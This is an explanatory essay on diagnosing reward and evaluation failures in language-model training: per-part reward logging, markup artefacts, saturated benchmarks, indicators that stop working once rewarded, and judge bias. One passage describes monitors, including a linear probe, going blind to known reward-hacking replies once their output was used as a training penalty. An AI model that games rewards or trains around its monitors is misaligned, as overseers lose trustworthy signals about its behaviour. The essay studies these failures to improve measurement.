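A total reward can hide which of its parts is failing. Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe such a failure in *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*. In an early version of their system, they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write software tools. Each tool was a Python function with a JSON schema specifying how other models should call it. The function named in the schema had to exist in the code.

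The reward had three parts. A program checked that the names and parameters matched, another model tried to answer test questions with the tool, and a judge model scored the quality of the code. The table shows the few steps just before and after the failure.

| Training step | Total reward | Test-question score | Named function missing (%) | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.026 | 0.557 | 1.0 | 0.670 |
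| 4 | 2.043 | 0.684 | 5.2 | 0.710 |
| 5 | 2.123 | 0.662 | 0.0 | 0.722 |
| 6 | 1.641 | 0.500 | 13.5 | 0.561 |
| 7 | 1.402 | 0.332 | 14.1 | 0.453 |

The test-question score fell at step 6 mainly because a tool that failed the naming check got zero. Tools that passed the check did almost as well as at step 5, answering an average of 5.26 of 8 test questions against 5.44. The totals alone don't show this difference, so they make it look as if the model had become worse at writing tools. According to Tam and colleagues, good tools in earlier steps had often split the work among several helper functions. The model learned that style and took it so far that the schema sometimes named a function that no longer existed.

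This reverses the usual pattern, since a style associated with good work damaged a constraint. Tam and colleagues conclude that developers should log each kind of violation separately. The record supports this advice for finding the cause of the failure but not for predicting it, because the share of missing functions was zero at step 5 and jumped at step 6, just as the total reward fell. Their proposed alarm, set at a 10 per cent failure rate on the first check, would also have gone off at steps 1 and 2, when the model was still learning the rule.

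The researchers argue, less convincingly, that the judge encouraged the failure by halving the score for a missing function instead of giving zero. But they also write that the system ended these attempts before the judge saw them. If so, the judge's partial credit could not have rewarded them, though it may still have favoured the style in tools that passed. The researchers changed both the judge's scoring and its instructions, and reported no run that tested either change alone.

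### When the measurement is at fault

Markup can make correct answers look wrong. When a model puts a program inside a JSON string, it sometimes writes line breaks in a form that stops the extracted code from running. Jadhav and colleagues report that success rates fell almost to zero until they corrected for this. Without the correction, a paired test would have shown a large and highly significant loss of programming ability when no such loss had occurred.

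*LatentMD* (2026) shows how large such an effect can be. It tested whether models marked the boundaries of Markdown text correctly, with and without a required wrapper. The models failed only with the wrapper on 4,509 prompts and only without it on 4, a difference far too large to attribute to chance (McNemar's statistic = 4,495). The result concerns the markup, not the quality of the text inside. Checking a sample of failed answers by hand is the easiest way to find out whether the markup or the text is at fault.

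Easy benchmarks can hide a real change. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, models rejected 79 of 80 flawed designs with one answer format and 80 of 80 with another. Because the first format missed only one design, the test had almost no room to show a benefit from the second. Losses can be just as hard to see, because a weakened model may still solve easy problems. The length penalties that Leng and colleagues tested lowered scores far more on AIME than on the easier MATH-500.

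An indicator can also stop working once it becomes part of the reward. Low likelihood of a reply given the request alone was a good warning sign when Yoon and colleagues trained only on checks. When they rewarded likelihood directly, its average rose from −1.50 to −0.68 while the replies got worse, and the worst model in the experiment scored best on this indicator.

However, it matters how training uses an indicator. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) tested four monitors, including a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. In some runs, the researchers added the monitor's output directly to the training loss as a penalty. Afterwards, none of the monitors raised any alarms on a fixed set of replies that included known examples of reward hacking, and this held for all three random seeds. When the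 researchers instead used the linear probe to adjust the reward, it still flagged nearly all the bad replies, with few false alarms.

A likely reason is that a direct penalty lets training change the activations until the monitor no longer responds, whereas a lower reward mainly makes the flagged behaviour less common. Even so, it is safest to keep at least one indicator entirely out of training.

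### How reliable are the judges?

For open-ended answers, the held-out measure is usually a judge model, which can share the biases of the reward. OpenAI's user trial of GPT-4o had this weakness because users' thumbs-up ratings were used in both training and testing. A judge from another company helps only if its preferences differ, and two judges trained on similar human choices may both favour long, confident answers.

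Yoon and colleagues rated leading models by averaging the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For their own trained models, they relied mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol. They also had it compare replies in pairs, showing each pair in both orders because judges can favour a reply for its position, and counted a win only if the same reply won both times. CALIF won 1,065 of 1,500 comparisons against training on checks alone and lost 222. The other 213 were ties, including every case where the verdict changed with the order, so position cannot explain CALIF's lead. A bias towards longer answers, shared by the judges, could still explain part of it.

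A further weakness is that the judge was meant to rate only how well the reply answered the request, but the instructions also include how well the reply "conforms to the constraints" in the same score. The score may therefore combine the two qualities that the experiment needed to separate.

A model's rating can also be too high if the judge used in training had the same instructions as the judge used for testing. Tülu 3 8B got a higher quality rating when trained with such a judge than when trained with CALIF. But its ComplexBench score for usefulness and accuracy fell from 58.89 before training to 55.73, while with CALIF it was almost unchanged at 58.60.

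Human labels can show how much a judge's mistakes matter. If a judge passes a share f of bad answers and fails a share g of good ones, then

measured loss = true loss × (1 − f − g).

In the LIFT experiments, the judge accepted 45 of the 78 constraints that human annotators rejected, so f was about 0.58. Even if that judge never failed a good answer, a true loss of 20 points would show up as only 8.4. The formula also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate before and after training. Over-optimisation makes that unlikely, since training favours the bad answers that a similar judge would accept. Developers therefore need human labels on the trained model's replies as well as on replies collected before training.
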